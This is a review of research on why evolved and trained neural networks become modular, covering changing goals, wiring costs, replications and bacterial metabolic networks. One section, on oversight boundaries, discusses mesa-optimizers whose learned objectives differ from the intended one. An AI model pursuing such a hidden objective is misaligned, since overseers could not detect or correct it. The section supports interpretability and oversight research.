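# Changing Goals and Wiring Costs as Causes of Modularity in Evolved and Trained Neural Networks

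## What a module is and why an overseer would want one

A system is modular if it consists of parts that function mostly on their own and interact only a little with one another. Living things are modular at almost every scale. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (Lorenz, Jeng and Deem, 2012) reviews examples ranging from pieces of proteins through gene networks and organs to food webs. Engineered devices are modular too, but networks produced by simulated evolution usually aren't. When researchers evolve small networks by selecting for performance on one fixed task, the winners tend to be highly interconnected, with no part that has a distinct function. *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) described this as the typical outcome of the models of evolution then in use. Organisms and simulated networks both arise by mutation and selection,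 so the simulations presumably leave out some pressure that exists in nature.

Lorenz and colleagues open with a parable by Herbert Simon that shows why modularity would be useful. Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches of about 1,000 parts each. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of about ten parts, so he loses little work to each call and prospers. Modules could similarly let evolution improve one part of an organism without wrecking the others. But selection acts on how well a design works now, and only a tiny fraction of working designs are modular. Lorenz and colleagues also point out that the best design for a given function is often not modular. It is therefore not obvious why a population facing one unchanging task would evolve modules.

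### Structure and function

A module is a group of units, such as artificial neurons, genes or proteins, that are densely connected to each other and sparsely connected to the rest of the network. Structural modularity is the degree to which a network's connections fall into modules, and anyone with the wiring diagram can measure it without knowing what the network does. Functional modularity is the degree to which separate parts of the network do separate jobs. Testing for it requires intervening on the network, usually by ablation, or switching off part of it to see which abilities suffer. The most convincing result is what neuroscientists call a double dissociation, in which damage to one part impairs job A but not job B, and damage to another part impairs B but not A.

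Structural modularity does not guarantee functional modularity. A network with two jobs might have two dense clusters of units. Each cluster could do one job, or each could do half of both, and the wiring diagram might look much the same either way. Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, studied this in toy neural networks simple enough to control precisely, and found that structural modularity does not in general make the parts specialize. An earlier version of the paper made an exception for extreme levels of structural modularity. A good structural score is therefore fairly weak evidence about function unless the separation is close to complete.

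In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) gave six language models of 24 to 123 billion parameters 46 tasks from four domains: language, formal reasoning, physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1% of neurons mattered most, then replaced the activity of those neurons with activity from a slightly altered problem that has a different answer. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% on other tasks in the same domain, against 2.5% on tasks in other domains. These models were not trained with a penalty on the number of active neurons. The idea that networks don't become modular unless training pushes them to is therefore too strong, at least for large models trained on varied text. However, Han and colleagues measured which neurons matter, not how they connect, so their result provides little evidence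 about structural modularity.

Defining modules as groups of units can also miss some modular organization. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, trained small networks on 11 cognitive tasks and tried to separate two of them: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger. In networks with one kind of activation function (the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output), ablating groups of units gave a clear double dissociation, with a score of 0.59. In networks with another kind, the same procedure scored 0.00. But when they ablated subspaces, meaning particular weighted combinations of all the units' activity, the score in those same networks rose to 0.37, and to 0.47 with a more flexible choice of combinations. The two tasks were therefore separable in these networks,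 even though no group of units was specific to either one.

Some papers use "functional modularity" in a weaker sense. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), for example, calculates one score from a network's weights and another from correlations between its units' activity, and calls the second functional. Correlated units may share a job or just receive the same input, and it is hard to tell which without an ablation.

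### Scoring the wiring

The standard score of structural modularity is Q, which Newman and Girvan (2004), in *Finding and evaluating community structure in networks*, introduced. It is the share of connections that fall inside modules, minus the share that would fall there by chance. For a given division of a network into modules,

Q = Σ [ l/L − (d/2L)² ]

where the sum runs over the modules, L is the number of connections in the whole network, l is the number inside the module, and d is the number of connection ends attached to the module's units. Every connection has two ends, so there are 2L ends in total. If connections fell at random, each end of a connection would land in the module with probability d/2L, and both would with probability (d/2L)².

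Take two triangles joined by a single edge. The network has six units and seven connections, hence 14 connection ends. Let each triangle be a module. It contains 3 of the 7 connections, and its units hold 2 + 2 + 3 = 7 of the 14 ends, so its chance share is (1/2)² = 1/4. The two triangles contribute equally, and

Q = 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) ≈ 0.36.

Subtracting the chance share matters because the raw share of internal connections is easy to maximize. Putting all six units in one module makes the raw share 1, but the chance share is also 1, so Q is 0. A bad division can score below zero. If each module takes two units from one triangle and the joining unit from the other, only one connection falls inside each module, and Q = 2 × (1/7 − 1/4) ≈ −0.21.

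The Q of a network is the highest Q that any division of it achieves, so computing it means searching over divisions. Newman (2006), in *Modularity and community structure in networks*, thinks it likely that no fast procedure always finds the best division, and offers an approximation. The method starts with a table that lists, for every pair of units, the number of connections between them minus the number expected by chance. The table's leading eigenvector gives each unit a positive or negative number, and the signs split the network into two groups. The method then splits each group the same way until no further split raises Q.

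Q can't exceed 1, and Newman and Girvan report that networks with strong community structure typically score between about 0.3 and 0.7. But values of Q are hard to compare across networks, partly because the maximum depends on the number of modules. With g equal modules and no connections between them, Q is 1 − 1/g, so a network of two equal modules can't score above 0.5. Networks with no meaningful parts can also score well. If a plain ring of 100 units is divided into ten arcs of ten, the share of connections that fall inside arcs is 0.9, compared with 0.1 expected by chance, so Q is 0.80. *Modularity from fluctuations in random graphs and complex networks* (2004) showed both numerically and analytically that even random graphs have modularity, because chance produces some clumps. This is a problem for experiments on connection costs, since a cost removes connections and sparse networks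 tend to score high anyway.

Many of the evolution experiments therefore use a normalized score,

Qm = (Q − Qrand) / (Qmax − Qrand)

where Qrand is the average Q of comparable random networks and Qmax is the Q of the most modular network attainable. A score of 0 means no more modular than chance, and 1 means as modular as possible. For the two triangles it is feasible to work this out in full. There are 54 ways to wire the six labelled units so that each keeps its number of connections. Their best Q averages 0.18, and none beats the 0.36 of two joined triangles, so the two triangles have a Qm of 1. A ring of six with one connection straight across the middle gives its units the same numbers of connections. Its Q is 0.12, which looks mildly modular, but its Qm is about −0.36, less modular than chance.

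Neither score was designed for neural networks, and both fit them awkwardly. Both are computed on a graph, so researchers must first convert the network's weights, which vary in sign and size, into connections. There are at least three ways to handle the weights, and none seems clearly right. Counting every nonzero weight as one connection treats negligible and decisive weights alike. Taking absolute values ignores the difference between excitation and inhibition. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) uses a signed version of Q, which scores the positive and negative connections separately and subtracts one result from the other.

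Weights are also a poor guide to how much two parts influence each other. Suppose unit A sends equally strong connections to B and C in another module, B and C respond identically, and they feed a unit D with opposite weights. A's effects on D cancel exactly, so ablating A would not change D, yet Q counts A's connections as strong links between the modules. A rise in Q is therefore a good reason to run a functional test, and any claim that rests on Q alone should be treated with suspicion.

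### Evolution, gradient descent and the retina task

The evidence on what causes modularity comes from two different ways of searching for a good network. An evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of networks, scores each on the task, and fills the next generation with randomly altered copies of the better ones. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, ran a typical one with 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. To choose a parent, the algorithm draws two networks at random and keeps the better one. The copy then has a 20% chance of gaining a connection and a 20% chance of losing one, plus smaller chances that individual weights and thresholds move up or down a step. These changes are made without regard to whether they help, and selection then favors the networks that perform better. Even for these tiny networks there are about 10⁹⁰ possible designs,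 so the population visits only a tiny fraction of them, and which ones it visits depends on how the algorithm alters and selects networks.

Gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks, works on a single network and does use information about direction. The programmer defines an error, a number that says how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones. Calculus gives the slope of that error with respect to every weight, and each weight w then takes a small step downhill:

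w ← w − η × (slope of the error with respect to w)

where η is a small step size. All the weights move at once, and the process repeats many times on fresh batches of examples. Unlike a mutation that deletes a connection outright, gradient descent on its own rarely leaves a weight at exactly zero, so the trained network usually stays fully wired and any structure has to show up in the sizes of the weights. A pressure that produces modules in an evolving population might do nothing under gradient descent, or might need a different form to work. Modern AI systems come from gradient descent, so the evolution experiments can't settle the practical question by themselves.

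Many of the evolution experiments share one test problem, the retina task. A small network receives eight inputs representing the pixels of a tiny retina, four on the left and four on the right. Certain patterns on the left count as a left object, and a slightly different set on the right counts as a right object. In the AND version, the network must output "true" only when there is an object on both sides. In the OR version, an object on either side is enough. There are 2⁸ = 256 possible images, so the experimenter can test the network on all of them and score it by the share it gets right.

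The task is useful because a person can see the natural way to split it. One part detects left objects, another detects right objects, and a small final part combines the two answers. Switching from AND to OR changes only the final part. But many tangled networks also solve the task. Knowing the natural split lets experimenters check a network's function as well as its structure. Clune and colleagues divided each evolved network into the modules that gave the highest Q, then checked whether the left and right inputs fell in different modules. They also looked for pairs of units whose outputs perfectly answered the left and right subproblems.

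Two hypotheses about the missing pressure toward modularity dominate this literature. The hypothesis of modularly varying goals is that networks become modular when the goal keeps switching between tasks that combine the same subproblems in different ways, such as with AND or with OR, because a modular network has to change only one part at each switch. The connection-cost hypothesis is that networks become modular when connections are penalized, because the networks that do the job with the lowest penalty tend to be modular. Kashtan and Alon reported modular networks under changing goals, and Clune and colleagues reported them under a connection cost even when the goal stayed fixed.

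### The boundaries an overseer would want

These questions matter outside biology because of a worry about what training produces. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent is an optimizer, since it searches through possible weights. Most trained networks are not optimizers. An image classifier, for example, maps pixels to labels without searching. But training could produce a network that does search, because searching is a good way to solve many tasks. The paper calls such a network a mesa-optimizer, and its objective may differ from the one it was trained on.

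Their example is an agent rewarded for reaching doors in mazes where every door happens to be red. An agent that aims for doors and an agent that aims for red things behave identically throughout training, so watching the agent in those mazes can't reveal which objective it has. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the first agent would go to the doors and the second to the red objects. Inspecting the network might reveal the objective without this test if a separate part of the network held it. But that is a further assumption, because Hubinger and colleagues say that a mesa-optimizer is the whole network running a certain kind of algorithm, not a separate agent inside it.

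An oversight boundary divides a model into parts that a human overseer would want to inspect or edit separately. Three such boundaries come up most often.

- Goals from world model. The world model is whatever the network has learned about how its environment works. If the objective sat in its own module, an overseer could read it, compare it with the intended one and perhaps replace it, while the network kept everything it knows about mazes.
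- Planning from perception. Perception turns raw input into a description of the situation, and planning searches through possible actions. With the two apart, an overseer could check whether a network plans at all, and could restrict the search without blinding the system.
- Dangerous knowledge from general ability. A developer might want to remove what a model knows about making weapons and keep its competence in ordinary chemistry. The removal has to take out the dangerous skill and spare the rest, which is why ablation matters more here than any score of the wiring.

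## Evolution experiments in which the goal keeps changing

The evidence for changing goals as a cause of modularity comes mostly from computer simulations that Uri Alon's group at the Weizmann Institute published between 2005 and 2009. *On the Origin of Modular Variation* (Lipson, Pollack and Suh, 2002) had already proposed that modularity arises in evolving systems as a response to a varying environment. In its simulations, modularity grew with the logarithm of the rate of variation, so each doubling of the rate added about the same amount of modularity.

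An organism in their model is an 8 × 8 table, A, whose entries are −1, 0 or +1. The table turns eight features of the environment, E, into eight traits, P, by the rule P = AE, so each trait is a sum of the environmental features weighted by one row of the table. Fitness depends on how close the traits come to a target whose entries are −1 or +1. A zero in the table means that one feature has no effect on one trait, so Lipson and colleagues treated the number of zeros as a correlate of modularity. A third of the entries were zero at the start, and this share rose when the environment changed quickly. They attributed the rise to selection for adaptability.

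Gardner and Zuidema, in *Is evolvability involved in the origin of modular variation?*, argue that zeros help for a simpler reason. A trait is a sum of plus and minus ones, and the fewer terms it has, the closer it tends to stay to zero, which is close to every possible target. Before any tuning of the table, a trait whose row has no zeros misses its target by about 2.5 on average, while a trait whose row is all zeros misses by exactly 1. To check their explanation, Gardner and Zuidema ran the simulation without mutation, so selection could only choose among the starting tables and no lineage could adapt. The average share of zeros still came out at 0.35 to 0.36 after 20 generations. They also point out that each trait depends only on its own row, so evolution can improve the traits independently whatever the table looks like. Modularity therefore can't speed up adaptation in this model.

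The objection looks right, and it suggests that a better experiment would need a measure of modularity that selection does not reward directly and a task in which improving one part can damage another.

### Logic circuits

Kashtan and Alon's 2005 experiments come much closer to this. They measured modularity with Qm but did not reward networks for a high Qm. In their main experiment, they evolved logic circuits, in which a single gate can serve two purposes at once, so a change that helps one can easily harm the other.

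The circuits consisted of NAND gates. A NAND gate takes two inputs and outputs "false" when both are true and "true" otherwise, and with enough of these gates one can compute any logical function. Each circuit had four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, and the fixed goal was

(X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

where XOR is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. In the varying regime, the goal switched every 20 generations between this and

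(X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W).

Both goals contain the same two subproblems, and only the last step differs.

When the goal was fixed, 36 of 50 runs found a perfect circuit, and the circuits had a Qm of 0.12, barely above chance. When the goal switched, all 50 runs succeeded and Qm was 0.54. The circuits from the switching runs had a part for each XOR and a small final part that combined the two outputs. The solutions for the two goals differed by only two connections, and populations that had been through many switches found the new solution well before the next switch.

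Changing two connections is enough to turn AND into OR, even though each operation takes more than one NAND gate. Let a be X XOR Y and b be Z XOR W. Each of these takes four gates, and three more can finish the circuit as follows, though the circuit that evolved may have been different.

| Gate | Inputs when the goal is AND | Inputs when the goal is OR |
|---|---|---|
| Gate 1 | a and b | a and a |
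| Gate 2 | b and b | b and b |
| Output gate | gate 1 and gate 1 | gate 1 and gate 2 |

Switching from one column to the other rewires one input of gate 1 and one input of the output gate. Gate 2 is unused while the goal is AND, and the eight gates that compute a and b never change.

The AND and OR goals require different answers on 8 of the 16 possible inputs, so a circuit that is perfect for AND gets only half the answers right when the goal changes to OR. A circuit that always outputs "true" would get 12 of 16. The descendants of the perfect circuit must therefore reach the new solution quickly or lose out to circuits that don't compute XOR at all. Selection favors modularity only indirectly in this setup, by favoring circuits that are a few mutations away from solving the other goal. A circuit with separate parts needs only two mutations.

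As a control, Kashtan and Alon switched the goal between unrelated random functions, and no modules appeared. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation, that any kind of disturbance makes networks modular, and shows that the goals have to share subproblems.

They also took modular circuits and evolved them under a fixed goal. The circuits lost their modular structure within tens of generations, as mutations that connected the modules spread through the population. So evolution under a fixed goal removes existing modules as well as failing to produce new ones, and the goal has to keep switching for modules to last. If gradient descent behaved the same way, a developer who varied the goals early in training and then fixed them would probably lose whatever modularity the early stage had produced.

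### The retina networks and the limits on wiring

The second experiment in the 2005 paper evolved small four-layer neural networks on the retina task, switching between its AND and OR versions. Qm was 0.15 with the goal fixed and 0.35 with the goal switching. The networks from the switching runs tended to follow the task's natural split. This experiment is the closest to modern AI systems, and its 0.20 rise in Qm is about half the 0.42 rise in circuits.

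Extra gates lowered a circuit's fitness, and each neuron could take only a limited number of inputs, so both kinds of network evolved under a limit on resources. The limit applied equally when the goal was fixed, so it can't explain the difference between the fixed and the varying runs. But the experiments tested changing goals only in combination with scarce wiring. It's quite possible that changing goals would produce little modularity in a network that could add connections freely, because a population could then keep a separate non-modular solution for each goal and switch between them with a few connections. Clune and colleagues later made the connection cost explicit and ran varying goals as a comparison.

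### Speed, and goals never seen before

Kashtan and Alon, now with Elad Noor, followed up in 2007 by asking whether changing goals also make evolution faster. They defined the speed-up S as the number of generations it takes to reach a goal that stays fixed, T, divided by the number it takes when the goal keeps switching between that one and related ones. One might expect S to be below 1, since the switching population spends much of its time on something else. In their logic circuits it was well above 1 for hard goals, and it grew roughly as

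S ∝ T^0.7

with an uncertainty of about 0.1 in the exponent. The time needed under switching is T/S, so it grows only as T^0.3. If one goal takes ten times as long as another when both are fixed, it takes only about twice as long under switching.

According to Lorenz and colleagues, Kashtan and his co-authors favored the explanation that a population working on a fixed goal can get stuck near a design that beats all its close variants but is still far from the best, and that a change of goal moves it away. Switching between unrelated random goals sometimes sped evolution up too, but not always. The speed-up is fairly weak evidence about modularity, because moving a population away from such a design would help whether or not its networks had any modules. In simulations on the NK model, a standard family of artificial fitness landscapes in which one can set how many genes interact, the effect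 reversed, and populations with a fixed goal evolved faster than populations with switching goals.

Giving the population a new goal is a better test of whether the evolved structure is useful. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2008), in *Facilitated Variation*, did this with logic circuits and with simulated RNA molecules, whose goal was to fold into a particular shape. Populations that had evolved under modularly varying goals adapted quickly to new combinations of familiar subgoals, and also to goals in which one of the subgoals was itself new. They should not have had this advantage if they had only stored a fixed set of solutions and the mutations that lead from one to the next.

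The same group also varied the goals across space instead of time, in simulations that Lorenz and colleagues summarize. Modules evolved when extinctions left places empty for newcomers to colonize, but without extinctions the networks became very good at their local goal and weren't modular. Variety in the environment apparently led to modularity only if lineages kept facing goals to which they weren't yet adapted. Unlike in the earlier work, mixing genetic material between individuals was very important for adapting fast enough.

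### A replication that mostly failed

All of these results come from one research group. In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time AI safety research program, tried to reproduce the retina experiment and mostly failed. Their networks were non-modular under the fixed goal and equally non-modular when the goal switched between AND and OR. The team got the same result with a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection strategies.

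Their setup differed from Kashtan and Alon's. They used a simpler rule for choosing which networks become parents, although they tried several such rules, and they left out the circuits, where the original effect was larger. They argued that if changing goals are as general a cause of modularity as the 2005 paper suggests, details like the selection rule shouldn't matter. This seems a fair point about generality, since anyone hoping to use changing goals in practice needs an effect that survives small changes of setup. It is a less convincing reason to doubt the original numbers. The mechanism depends on how fast a population recovers after each switch, and the rule for choosing parents affects both how fast good variants spread and how much variety is left for the next switch.

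The team had two explanations for the failure. The more interesting one is that switching back and forth between the same two goals is the wrong kind of change. A modular network should cope fairly well with any new combination of the subproblems, but the experiment only switches between AND and OR. Among the enormous number of tangled designs, there may be a pair that solves the two goals and differs by even less than the modular pair does. If a modular circuit needs two rewirings for each switch and some tangled circuit needs only one, repeated switching will favor the tangled one. On this view, the population adapts to that particular switch, much as a population with a fixed goal adapts to its goal.

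The other explanation is that their search never reached the modular solutions. The team had not yet distinguished between the two explanations when they reported the result. One way to do so would be to start a population from a hand-built modular network and keep switching the goal. If non-modular networks displaced it, that would support the tuning explanation. If the modular network persisted, the problem would be with the search.

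The tuning explanation can't fully explain the results, since Kashtan and Alon did get modules from this kind of repeated switching. The 2008 results on unfamiliar goals also count against it to some extent, at least for circuits and RNA. Whether a non-modular shortcut exists, and whether evolution finds it, may depend on the size of the network and the limits on its wiring, but nobody seems to have tested this.

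The team's proposed remedy was to draw the goals at random from a large set, all with the same subproblems, and never show the same goal twice. No particular switch would then recur, so there would be nothing to tune to, and the only lasting advantage would lie in having solved the subproblems separately. The retina task is too small for this. There are only 16 ways to combine two yes-or-no answers into a third, and only ten of them depend on both answers, so the supply of new goals would run out almost immediately. The team suggested a task with two handwritten digits instead. The network sees the digits M₁ and M₂ side by side and has to output

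a × M₁ + b × M₂

where a and b change every so often during training. The network doesn't receive a and b as inputs and can learn about them only through its errors. Recognizing each digit stays useful throughout, while the arithmetic at the end keeps changing. The team acknowledged that this might not work either, because the search might be unable to keep up with constant random changes and never settle on a good solution. They also meant the digit version for networks trained by gradient descent, so even a success there would leave the disagreement about the 2005 evolution experiment where it was.

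Another difficulty is deciding when goals "share subproblems". The subproblems are easy to see in the retina task, but the hypothesis needs a definition for other tasks, and the AI Safety Camp team found none in the papers that proposed the hypothesis. The team defined a change from goal L₁ to goal L₂ as modular if some network N₁ does well on L₁, some network N₂ does well on L₂, and the two networks have identical weights everywhere except inside a single module.

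A commenter soon found a problem with this. Large networks often have far more weights than a task needs. If 10% of the weights are enough, one can put the whole solution to L₁ in them, then replace it with the whole solution to L₂ without changing the other 90%. Any two goals then count as modularly related, however little they have in common. The team accepted the criticism. A natural fix would be to require that the unchanged weights contribute to solving both goals, but this needs a threshold for how much they must contribute. The problem hardly arises for small circuits with a limited number of gates, but it does for networks with billions of weights, so whether a training regime varies its goals "modularly" is currently more a matter of judgment than measurement.

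The larger of the two effects from 2005 still seems to lack an independent replication. This is odd, because the team included the circuit experiment in a published list of experiments that others could take up, and added that Kashtan still had the original code and seemed happy to share it.

### Bacteria in stable and changing habitats

If changing goals produce modules in simulations, organisms from changeable habitats should be more modular than organisms from stable ones. Parter, Kashtan and Alon (2007), in *Environmental variability and modularity of bacterial metabolic networks*, tested this on 117 species of bacteria. In a metabolic network, each unit is a chemical in the cell, and two chemicals are connected when a reaction turns one into the other. Parter and colleagues removed very common chemicals such as water, which would otherwise connect nearly all the others, and computed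 Qm for each species.

They then ranked the species in six classes by how variable their habitats are. From least to most variable, the classes were bacteria that can live only in or on a host, where conditions are steady; bacteria of specialized environments such as marine thermal vents; aquatic bacteria; bacteria that live both inside and outside hosts; bacteria with several very different habitats; and soil bacteria. The correlation between this ranking and Qm was 0.63. Most modules in species from variable habitats also matched a single known function, such as making amino acids, while those in species from constant habitats were usually mixtures of functions.

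One comparison in the paper closely resembles the simulations with a frozen goal. *E. coli* moves between the gut and the outside world, while its relative *Buchnera* lives inside aphids and supplies them with amino acids. *E. coli* has two separate pathways that turn the chemical PRPP into AICAR, one while making histidine and the other while making purines. Keeping them separate is useful because the surroundings sometimes supply histidine or purines, and the cell then needs only one of the pathways. *Buchnera* has to make histidine for its host all the time. Because that need no longer varies, the purine pathway can get its AICAR from the histidine pathway, and the two have partly merged.

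The correlation between habitat variability and modularity is weaker evidence than it first appears, partly because bacteria from variable habitats also tend to have larger metabolic networks. Parter and colleagues controlled for network size in two ways. When they reduced every network to 60 chemicals, the correlation was still 0.59. When they removed the effect of size statistically, it fell to 0.24, which means habitat accounted for about 6% of the variance in modularity instead of about 40%. The lower figure deserves more weight, because reducing a network to 60 chemicals involved collapsing chains and loops of reactions, which changes the wiring that Qm measures. The habitat classes are also very uneven. Only 12 of the 117 species are specialized, aquatic or soil bacteria, so the result depends mostly on a contrast between host-bound bacteria and the rest.

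A correlation also can't show the direction of causation. Zhou and Nakhleh (2012), in *Convergent evolution of modularity in metabolic networks through different community structures*, point out that species with modular metabolisms may adapt more easily and so spread to more habitats. Modularity may also not require an environment that changes over time. Samal, Wagner and Martin (2011), in *Environmental versatility promotes modularity in genome-scale metabolic networks*, asked whether modularity could be a by-product of having to survive in several chemical environments. They defined a module differently, as a set of reactions whose rates are fully coupled, and found that networks able to sustain life in more environments are more modular. On this account, a bacterium has modules because it needs many abilities, not because modules help its lineage adapt quickly to new goals.

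Takemoto and Borjigin (2011), in *Metabolic Network Modularity in Archaea Depends on Growth Conditions*, did not find the correlation between habitat variability and modularity in 45 species of archaea, single-celled organisms that form a separate domain of life from bacteria. They acknowledged that this was only a mild challenge to the correlation, because most archaea in the sample live in narrow habitats and only four species were in the most variable class. However, species that build their own organic compounds from simple carbon sources had more modular metabolic networks than those that have to take them in, and species that grow best at high temperatures had less modular networks than the others.

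Takemoto (2013), in *Does Habitat Variability Really Promote Metabolic Network Modularity?*, reanalyzed 115 of the original bacterial species using the same habitat classes and a newer database of metabolic reactions. The correlation between habitat variability and modularity was −0.03. To check that the difference from the original result didn't come from the method, Takemoto repeated the analysis with an older version of the database and found a correlation of 0.31. That is half of what Parter and colleagues reported, but Takemoto used a rank correlation and drew the connections somewhat differently, so the two numbers aren't closely comparable.

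Takemoto's explanation is that the older maps were incomplete in a way that happened to favor the hypothesis. In the newer database, a species' network had on average 59% more chemicals and 69% more connections. In species from variable habitats, the new connections more often joined chemicals that were already on the map, which blurs the boundaries between modules. In host-bound species, they more often came with new chemicals and whole new pathways, which leaves the existing modules intact. Qm therefore fell mainly in the species that had looked most modular. Takemoto says this explanation is partly speculation, but it fits the data, since Qm dropped more in species where a larger share of the new connections joined chemicals already on the map.

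In a larger set of 383 bacteria, Takemoto found that modularity varied with growth conditions. It was slightly lower in species that need oxygen and in species that live in extreme heat. Zhou and Nakhleh, whose sample also included archaea and more complex organisms, likewise found a link between modularity and growth conditions and no link between modularity and habitat variability.

Takemoto doesn't conclude that habitats have no influence, and suggests that the six classes may be too crude to capture how variable a habitat is. The classes are also a poor measure of what Kashtan and Alon varied. In their simulations, the same subproblems kept returning in new combinations, and no modules evolved in the control, where the goals were unrelated and the subproblems didn't recur. Soil may be a highly variable habitat, but its rank doesn't show which of these two kinds of change a soil bacterium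 faces.

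## Evolution experiments in which connections carry a cost

A cost on connections acts in every generation, even when the goal stays fixed, whereas changing goals can favor modules only while the goal keeps switching. In a nervous system, each connection takes material to build and energy to maintain and use, and long connections also delay signals. Clune and colleagues trace the idea that selection for lower connection costs might create modules as a side effect back to an 1899 work by the neuroscientist Santiago Ramón y Cajal. Nobody had tested the idea in an evolving population before their 2013 paper. In earlier simulations of networks that learn, penalizing connection length increased modularity under one learning algorithm but not under others.

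There is good evidence that nervous systems economize on wiring. Clune and colleagues cite studies, on the cerebral cortex and the worm *C. elegans* among others, which suggest that evolution has kept total wiring length short, both by avoiding long connections and by placing neurons near the ones they connect to. Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Evolutionary Origins of Hierarchy* that the strength of this selection is still an open question. Finding short wiring in a modular brain also doesn't show that one caused the other. Biologists can't change how strongly selection acts against connections in living animals and wait for their brains to evolve, so the causal evidence comes from simulations.

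### The retina task with a price on wiring

Clune and colleagues used the AND version of the retina task and kept it fixed throughout. They compared two conditions, with 50 trials of 25,000 generations each. Selection depended only on performance in the first condition, and on both performance and the cost of the network's connections in the second. They analyzed the best network at the end of each trial.

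The cost of a network was the sum of the squared lengths of its connections, so one connection of length 2 added as much as four of length 1. The inputs and the output had fixed positions, with the eight inputs in a row, left pixels on the left and right pixels on the right. The program placed the hidden units where they made the sum smallest. Because the lengths are squared, that put each hidden unit at the average position of the units it connected to. A unit that took input only from left pixels therefore ended up on the left with short connections, while a unit that took input from both sides ended up near the middle with longer ones.

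The algorithm gave connection cost less weight than performance. It compared two networks at a time, using performance alone in 75% of comparisons and both performance and cost in the other 25%. When it used both, a network won outright only if it was at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. Using both in every comparison led to similar results.

| Measure | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
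|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Networks with left and right inputs in different modules | 0% | 56% |
| Networks with a pair of units that answer the left and right subproblems perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median share of images classified correctly | 98% | 100% |
| Median generations to adapt from AND to OR | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from OR to AND | 222.5 | 12 |

The rise in Q is the least informative of these results. Clune and colleagues reported plain Q rather than the normalized Qm, and the networks that evolved under a connection cost were sparser, so Q would have risen somewhat even if the remaining connections had been placed at random.

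Chance is unlikely to explain why 56% of networks put the left and right inputs in separate modules, because a random split of eight inputs into two modules of four would do so in only 1 of 35 cases. But the left pixels are neighbors, so a penalty on connection length favors grouping them whatever the task is. Clune and colleagues tested the role of geometry in two ways. When they shuffled the input positions at the start of each trial, median Q was still 0.35, not significantly different from the result without shuffling. When they penalized the number of connections instead of their length, Q and performance were again significantly higher than without a penalty. The 39% of networks with a unit for each subproblem are probably the best evidence that the modules reflect the task, because position alone would not make a unit compute the right answer.

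In the other 44% of networks, the best division into two modules did not fully separate left from right, a high failure rate for a task with such an obvious split. The 95% confidence interval for the median Q was also wide, from 0.25 to 0.45, perhaps because the runs fell into two groups, those that found the split and those that didn't.

The cost improved performance, which is a little surprising because it is an additional constraint. Without the cost, the median network got about five of the 256 images wrong. Clune and colleagues needed 110 trials with the cost and 320 without it to collect 50 perfect networks for a later test. They suggest that a network with fewer connections has fewer settings to get right, and that a mutation in a modular network does less damage because its effects stay inside one part.

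Clune and colleagues also tested whether something other than the connection cost was responsible. A second objective might help by keeping the population more varied, so they gave each network a random number in place of its cost and selected for high numbers. This did not raise modularity or performance. In another test, they made mutations up to ten times as likely to remove a connection as to add one. The networks didn't become sparser or more modular, presumably because selection kept the connections they were using.

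The effect also appeared in two sets of logic problems. The first consisted of five separate XOR functions, each with its own pair of inputs, and the second of XOR functions nested inside each other. With a connection cost, nearly every trial produced separate modules for the separate problems, while almost none did without one. Another group, which had read a preprint of the paper, found that a connection cost also leads to modules in evolved communication networks for computer chips.

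### Where the cheap solutions are

To understand why the cost had this effect, Clune and colleagues looked for the best performance a network can reach at each combination of cost and Q. They couldn't check every design, and none of the more than two billion networks they generated at random performed well. So they wrote a search algorithm that rewards a network for performing well and for having a cost and Q unlike those of the networks already found. They combined 30 runs of it into a map of the best performance found at each cost and Q.

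Perfect networks occurred throughout the map, including the region of high cost and low Q. Selection for performance alone therefore does not push a population out of that region, and many of the runs without a connection cost ended there. But below a cost of about 125, perfect networks with lower costs were more modular, and those with the lowest costs were all highly modular. Selection for lower connection costs moves a population toward these networks, so it becomes more modular.

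The map is a sample, since the search may have missed good networks at some points. If it is roughly right, it also suggests that above the threshold, a network's connection cost can fall without the network becoming more modular. A weak penalty might therefore remove much of the wiring without creating modules. The threshold applies to this task and this measure of cost, and there is no obvious way to predict it for others.

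### A task with no parts to separate

Clune and colleagues also tried a task without a natural split, in which the network has to tell whether any four of the eight pixels are on. The answer depends on the total, so it can't be worked out from a single yes-or-no answer for each half of the retina. Q was lower than on the ordinary retina task, but still clearly higher with a connection cost than without one.

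If a connection cost raises Q whether or not the task has parts, then a rise in Q doesn't show that the network's modules match parts of the task. The likely explanation is that sparse networks tend to be more modular, whatever the task. Mengistu and colleagues generated 20,000 random networks for every possible number of connections, requiring only that a path lead from each input to the output. These networks had not been selected for any task, yet those with fewer connections had higher Q.

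Espinosa-Soto (2018), in *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity*, measured how much sparseness alone can raise Q. Random networks of ten units had an average Q of 0.278 with 20 connections and 0.135 with 50, but the two groups didn't differ on a score that compares each network with random networks of the same density. This roughly twofold difference in Q is similar to the 2.3-fold increase that the connection cost produced in the retina experiment, though the figures aren't directly comparable because the random networks weren't layered like the retina networks.

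Espinosa-Soto then tested whether sparseness had any further effect, using simulated gene networks in which ten genes switch each other on and off until their activity settles into a pattern. Networks were first selected for reaching one pattern, and then for also reaching a second from a different starting state. Five genes had the same state in both patterns and five had to differ, so connections between the two groups tended to interfere. The normalized score for this division, in standard deviations above the random average, rose from −0.14 to 2.57. In networks with about 70 of the 100 possible connections, it still rose from 0.07 to 1.29. When networks were selected for only one pattern, they stayed slightly less modular than chance even when the expected number of connections was lowered from 40 to 20.

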